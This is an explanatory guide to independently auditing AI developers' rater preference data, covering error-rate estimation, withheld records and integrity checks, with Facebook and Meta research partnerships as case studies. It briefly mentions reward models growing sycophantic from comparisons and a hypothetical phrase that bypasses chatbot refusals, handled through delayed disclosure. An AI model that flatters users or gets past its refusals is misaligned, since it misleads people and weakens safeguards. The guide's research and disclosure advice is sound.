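| A persuasive wrong answer beat a correct one | 33 | More time or better tools for raters |
| None of the answers was correct | 15 | A way for raters to reject every answer |
| The instructions favoured the wrong answer | 12 | Better instructions |

In this example, 55 per cent of the wrong approvals look like cases of misled raters. The margin of error is wide, at about 13 points either way, but the problem would be common even at the low end of that range.

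No calculation on the other fields could produce this table. In the well-water example, a program could use those fields to work out that the rater took 70 seconds and chose the longer answer, but not that the longer answer was false, that the shorter one was right, or that the rater had found the false one "more reassuring". A careful rater choosing between two wrong answers could leave the same numbers in the log.

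An AI grader could do much of the reading, but the team would still need human verdicts on a sample of the same comparisons to measure the grader's error rates. Suppose it flags 22 per cent of preferred answers as wrong. If it catches 95 per cent of wrong answers but also flags 15 per cent of right ones, about 9 per cent of the preferred answers are actually wrong. If it catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and flags 2 per cent of right ones, the figure is about 29 per cent.

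The academics who designed the study don't have to do this reading. If the developer objects to their doing it, the data centre could hire independent doctors and chemists and give the academics only their verdicts. But the developer's own staff can't replace independent readers, because they would be grading their employer's work.

Before anything leaves the environment, the team submits its overall rate, margin of error, table of causes, country table and code to the output checker. The checker asks the team to combine Ireland and Kenya in the country table. The team also wants to quote a parent's question about a sick baby, but the checker rejects the quote and accepts an invented question that illustrates the same mistake.

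The team can now publish, but it shouldn't give up its access yet. Peer reviewers may ask for another calculation months later, so the team should request an end date that leaves time to respond. The developer can impose its own deletion rules only if the request includes them. In the ChatGPT study, the vendor deleted the job data when the work was complete, which protected the users but meant nobody could rerun the analysis on the same records.

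## Checking that the records are complete and publishing independently

The team in the last example could publish the wrong rate even if it made no mistakes, because it drew its sample from records that the developer supplied, which may be incomplete. Every arrangement described so far has this weakness. Keeping the data in a secure environment so that researchers can't remove it doesn't prove that the company supplied all of it. Two projects with Facebook and its parent company, Meta, ran into this problem, although nobody has shown that the company meant to deceive the researchers.

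### The missing half of Facebook's US users

Facebook shared data with academics through the research consortium Social Science One so they could study misinformation. The dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers summarising how people interacted with 38 million links, according to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*.

On 10 September 2021 Facebook announced that it had accidentally left about half of its US users, those with no detectable political leaning, out of data it had given to researchers. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error when he compared the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. Facebook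 blamed a "technical error", Engadget reported.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reported how the faulty data had affected their results in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Their estimate of the share of clicks in the dataset that went to fake news fell from 10 per cent to 7 per cent with the corrected data. Figures from the research company Nielsen had already put the share at 7 per cent for the same links, but it had been unclear whether the gap came from some other difference, such as the use of phones rather than desktop computers.

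The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so deliberate concealment is unlikely. The dataset also included only links with at least 100 public shares, a limit that Facebook had disclosed but that distorted the results even more. Across all links, Nielsen's figure for fake news was 2.5 per cent. A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake by exporting only the comparisons for which raters had written a reason. The export would then leave out raters who skipped that box, perhaps because they were in a hurry.

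### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 a group of academics began working with Facebook to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals, and that users would have to consent to take part. Facebook planned to release de-identified data so that others could check the results. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

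Wagner, who sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings, explained how the two sides divided the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and declined to become temporary employees, which meant they couldn't see individual users' raw data. They checked code and watched on shared screens as Meta's researchers ran analyses. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics design new features to test.

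Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't consider it a model for later projects. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta refused a team's request for data on the connections between users. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

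He was also unsure about the order of publication. Meta's staff recommended finishing four papers first. They expected these papers to be among the least likely to find large effects, but the papers were also the quickest to analyse.

Other accounts are more favourable to Meta. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, the company supplied virtually all the data they requested and didn't try to influence the work. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two academics who worked on the project, strongly reject a claim that the industry partners controlled how researchers coded variables. These accounts are compatible with Wagner's concern, because a company can grant nearly every request without researchers knowing what else they could have requested.

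The most serious dispute concerns a study by Guess and colleagues (2023), which compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the usual feed. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the usual feed, some to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study didn't report these changes. Using the Social Science One dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent around that time. Much of the usual feed's apparent advantage may therefore have been temporary.

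*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the study's researchers stand by their process and results, and say they warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of untrustworthy content differed from the study's and that the two periods didn't match exactly. The public can't settle the question, because a leaked congressional memo describes only 12 of the 63 changes.

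Preregistration committed the researchers to a plan, but it didn't require Meta to keep its feed the same or report any changes. Researchers studying raters face the same risk if a vendor changes the instructions, time limit or pay partway through the period being studied. They should ask the developer for a dated list of all these changes and a signed statement that the list is complete. They should also ask in writing what other records exist about the same comparisons, because a developer that answers only precise questions may never mention a second log.

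### What a missing tenth can hide

Suppose raters made 10,000 comparisons and preferred a wrong answer in 2,000 of them, so the true approved-but-wrong rate is 20 per cent. Before the researcher arrives, the developer removes the 1,000 comparisons it considers most likely to contain errors. It can find them without experts by picking difficult medical questions on which raters disagreed or worked very fast. Half of the removed comparisons contain a wrong choice. The researcher therefore receives 9,000 comparisons with 1,500 wrong choices, a rate of 16.7 per cent.

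In general, if p is the true rate, h the share of records withheld and q the error rate among those records, then

Observed rate = (p − h × q) / (1 − h)

With p = 0.20, h = 0.10 and q = 0.50, this gives (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.167.

| Error rate among the withheld tenth | Rate the researcher would observe |
|---|---|
| 20% (no worse than the rest) | 20.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

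A researcher can't detect this error from the usual margin of error. A sample of 1,300 of these records, ten from each rater, would typically produce an estimate of 16.7 per cent with a margin of 2.8 points. The range, 13.9 to 19.5 per cent, doesn't include the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the range without correcting the estimate.

If researchers find out that a tenth of the records are missing, they can still calculate the range of possible error rates. For example, if they find 1,500 errors in the 9,000 comparisons they have, the error rate is 16.7 per cent. Across all 10,000 comparisons, it would be 15 per cent if none of the missing records contained an error and 25 per cent if all of them did. Publishing that range, with an explanation of the gap, is more honest than publishing 16.7 per cent alone.

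### Five ways to look for missing records

The table shows how researchers and auditors could adapt five checks to preference data. None of these checks is yet an established way to test a commercial developer's rater records.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Would it reveal the missing tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of records against vendor invoices | Missing batches and large gaps | Substituted records, and work that nobody invoiced | Yes, if the vendor billed per comparison |
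| Fingerprints fixed before the request | Later deletions, edits and substitutions | Anything removed before the fingerprint | Yes, if the developer took fingerprints on delivery |
| Random sampling by the researcher | A flattering selection from the list | Records missing from the list | Only if the list comes from the vendor |
| Raters' own copies or testimony | Missing projects, subjects or rejected work | Whatever the volunteers never saw or don't remember | Possibly |
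| Retraining a small reward model | Data that can't explain the model's strong habits | Small gaps | Probably not |

Counting the records takes the least work. If the vendor billed for 10,000 comparisons and the researcher can find only 9,000, the developer has to explain the difference. The vendor should send invoices directly to the regulator or auditor, because a developer that withholds records might also withhold an invoice. Some vendors may bill by the hour, in which case weekly delivery receipts would be more useful. The count also fails if the developer fills the gap with 1,000 easier comparisons from another project, because the total would still match the invoice. If a tenth of those contained an error, the observed error rate would fall further, to 16 per cent.

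A hash function can expose that substitution, because it turns each record into a short code that changes with any edit. When a batch arrives, the developer could calculate a code for every record, combine them into one code for the batch, and send that to a regulator or data centre. The developer should add a secret random number to each record before calculating its code. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the code.

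The check depends more on when the developer calculates the fingerprint than on the mathematics. A developer that removes the thousand records before calculating the fingerprint will pass. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a similar limit in verifying training, where hashes guarantee only that the developer used the supplied data. Weekly fingerprints would help because the developer would commit to each one before anyone had requested the records or measured their errors.

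Researchers should choose the sample themselves because a sample chosen by the company can deceive even a careful reader. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how a company whose model discriminates could pick a subset of its data that passes a fairness test. They designed the subset to differ as little as possible from the full data, so that statistical tests for manipulation might not detect it. In their set-up, a supervisor compares the subset with the full dataset, so a similar check on raters' records would need access to all the records.

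*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) cites a proof that if a company's model is flexible enough, an auditor who can only query it has no better strategy than choosing test cases uniformly at random. The paper also shows that a company can still change its model's behaviour on cases outside the audit. Larger audits reduce the scope for this but don't remove it. Similarly, a developer that learned which 1,300 records the researcher wanted could tidy up only those. The developer should therefore finalise the full list of records before the researcher draws the random numbers that select the sample.

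A researcher can detect missing records by drawing record numbers at random from the vendor's list, but not from a list the developer has already shortened. If the developer has removed a tenth of the records, the chance that all 50 records in a sample from the vendor's list are still there is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the developer has removed only one record in a hundred, the chance is about 61 per cent, so the researcher could easily miss a small gap.

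Raters can provide a second source to compare with the dataset, as Facebook's own public report did for Giglietto. They may be able to obtain their own files under the GDPR, and even without a file they may remember a project about infant health that is missing from the data. If volunteers supplied 30 randomly chosen records, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that none came from the missing tenth, though in practice the records would not be random. Tech Policy Press' *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters* says that asking people to donate data solves many privacy problems but can be costly at the scale some research needs. Someone other than the vendor should match the files to the dataset, so that the raters' employer doesn't learn who helped.

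Retraining would probably miss this case, though it sounds like the most powerful check. The researcher trains a small reward model on the supplied comparisons and tests whether it shares the known biases of the developer's model, such as favouring long or agreeable answers. In the earlier subset experiment, training on less than a third of the comparisons made a model as sycophantic as training on the full set, so losing a tenth might make no visible difference. A mismatch wouldn't prove that records were missing either, because the chatbot might have acquired the bias from example answers before any training on comparisons.

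A stricter version repeats part of the developer's own training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that a developer give a trusted verifier its data, its code and the copies of the model it saved during training. The verifier starts from one saved copy, trains on the data the developer says came next, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. On a small language model, this exposed secret additions equal to 5 per cent of a segment's data when they were of a different kind from the rest, and 50 per cent when they were of the same kind. Tests of what the model had memorised, which need less computation, missed the additions because the verifier can't test for records it doesn't know exist.

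Comparisons that the developer used in training but hid from the researcher are secret additions of this sort. But Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data aren't known in advance. The protocol might work for the reward model, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but they didn't test one. It also wouldn't find records that the vendor or developer discarded before training.

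The best affordable combination of checks is an invoice count, fingerprints taken on delivery, and a sample drawn from the vendor's list. Together they would reveal the missing tenth unless the vendor helped to hide it. The other two checks are worth adding if raters volunteer or the developer already shares its reward model. AlgorithmWatch asked the European Commission to ensure that companies report data accurately under the DSA. Regulators could make the first three checks a condition of access.

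### Reviewing a draft

A developer has good reasons to read a draft before publication, since it may spot a trade secret or factual mistake that the output checker missed. The agreement should limit the developer's review to secrets on the agreed list, personal data and factual corrections. Thirty days would be enough for a paper based on 1,300 comparisons, with ten more for a revised version. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the researcher should be free to publish. An independent person named in advance by both sides should settle disagreements. The paper should mark where anything is missing.

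Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted limits on their control over what outside researchers publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR let them approve which non-public evidence it could disclose about them, but gave them no editorial control. The publication duty in the EU's Digital Services Act should also keep a company from blocking a finding it dislikes.

The agreement should also cover what the developer says in public. Meta wanted to release its own statement about the first four election papers before they appeared, but held back after the lead academics objected. Wagner thought some of the claims it later made went beyond the evidence. Under the project's original rules, Meta's executives could see the results only a few weeks before publication. A similar rule for preference data would give a developer time to prepare a response, or start correcting its raters'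 instructions, without giving it months to shape the news coverage. The researchers should decide which results to publish first.

### Money and undisclosed ties

If the developer pays researchers to measure its errors, readers will reasonably wonder whether the payment affected the result. The developer should pay to prepare the records, and a foundation, university or public body should pay the experts. Wagner observed, however, that the academics in the election project could refuse company money because their universities had other resources, which many researchers elsewhere lack. A public fund for expert checking would let more of them take part.

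Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough for the journal to require disclosure. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one of these ties.

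Editors with recent company ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers disclosed the ties. A check of editors' CVs found that public records covered only 14 per cent of the years in which the editors received company funding, so the true figures are probably higher.

These results come from a preprint, and a tie doesn't prove that a finding is wrong. The definition of a tie is also broad, since it counts a Google grant even if the paper is about Facebook. But ties were most common in research on people sharing misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work, which is consistent with companies steering attention towards users. A similar bias in research on chatbots would produce many studies of careless raters and few of the instructions and time limits that companies gave them.

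Researchers studying preference data should list any jobs, grants, computing credits or joint papers they have had with AI companies, including the developer's competitors, in the past five years. Journals should ask editors and reviewers for the same list.

### Findings that reveal a security flaw

A study of wrong answers might reveal something more dangerous, such as a phrase in the rater instructions that reliably gets past the chatbot's refusals. Publishing it immediately would help attackers. Security researchers commonly tell the company first and give it about 90 days to fix the flaw before they publish the details. The access agreement could adopt that period and name a specialist to decide whether a finding qualifies for the delay.

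The delay should apply only to the details that an attacker could use. Otherwise, a developer could call an embarrassing error rate a security problem and hold up the whole paper. If researchers discover a problem that could harm people while the paper goes through review, such as the chatbot telling parents to boil water to remove nitrate, they should alert the developer and the health authorities the same day.

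### Legal threats and withdrawn access

A company can discourage research by suing even if it eventually loses. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about the platform, and accused it of breaking the terms of service by scraping data. A federal judge dismissed the case about eight months later, and X appealed. A university can support a researcher through such a case more easily than a small non-profit.

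An access agreement should include a promise not to sue or report researchers for good-faith work within its terms, and should give them a chance to correct an accidental breach before any penalty. The vendor should sign the promise too, since it might claim that the study exposed its secrets. A 2024 EU directive on abusive lawsuits lets courts in cross-border civil cases dismiss manifestly unfounded claims against people who take part in public debate. The directive wouldn't protect a researcher who had actually published a secret in breach of a valid agreement.

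Companies can also stop cooperating. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data that volunteers had donated. By September 2024, according to Bagchi and colleagues, Facebook had not updated the Social Science One dataset since 2022. Jackson reported that there was no partnership to study the 2024 US election. Under the DSA, the regulator decides when vetted access ends, but a developer running a voluntary programme may be able to end access whenever the results look bad.

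The agreement should allow early termination only for listed reasons, such as a leak, and require the developer to state its reason in writing. The researcher should remain free to publish results that the output checker has already approved. The data centre should keep a sealed copy of the sample and the code for perhaps two years, so that the team can answer peer reviewers and another approved team can repeat the analysis. If the developer ends access early, the paper should report this and how much work was left.

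Researchers can also protect themselves against losing access early by having experts check the comparisons in random order. If the developer ends access after 700 of the 1,300, those 700 are a random sample of the supplied records. The margin of error grows from 3 points to about 3.6, still precise enough to publish. If the experts started with the easiest questions instead, the partial results could make the raters look much more accurate than they were.
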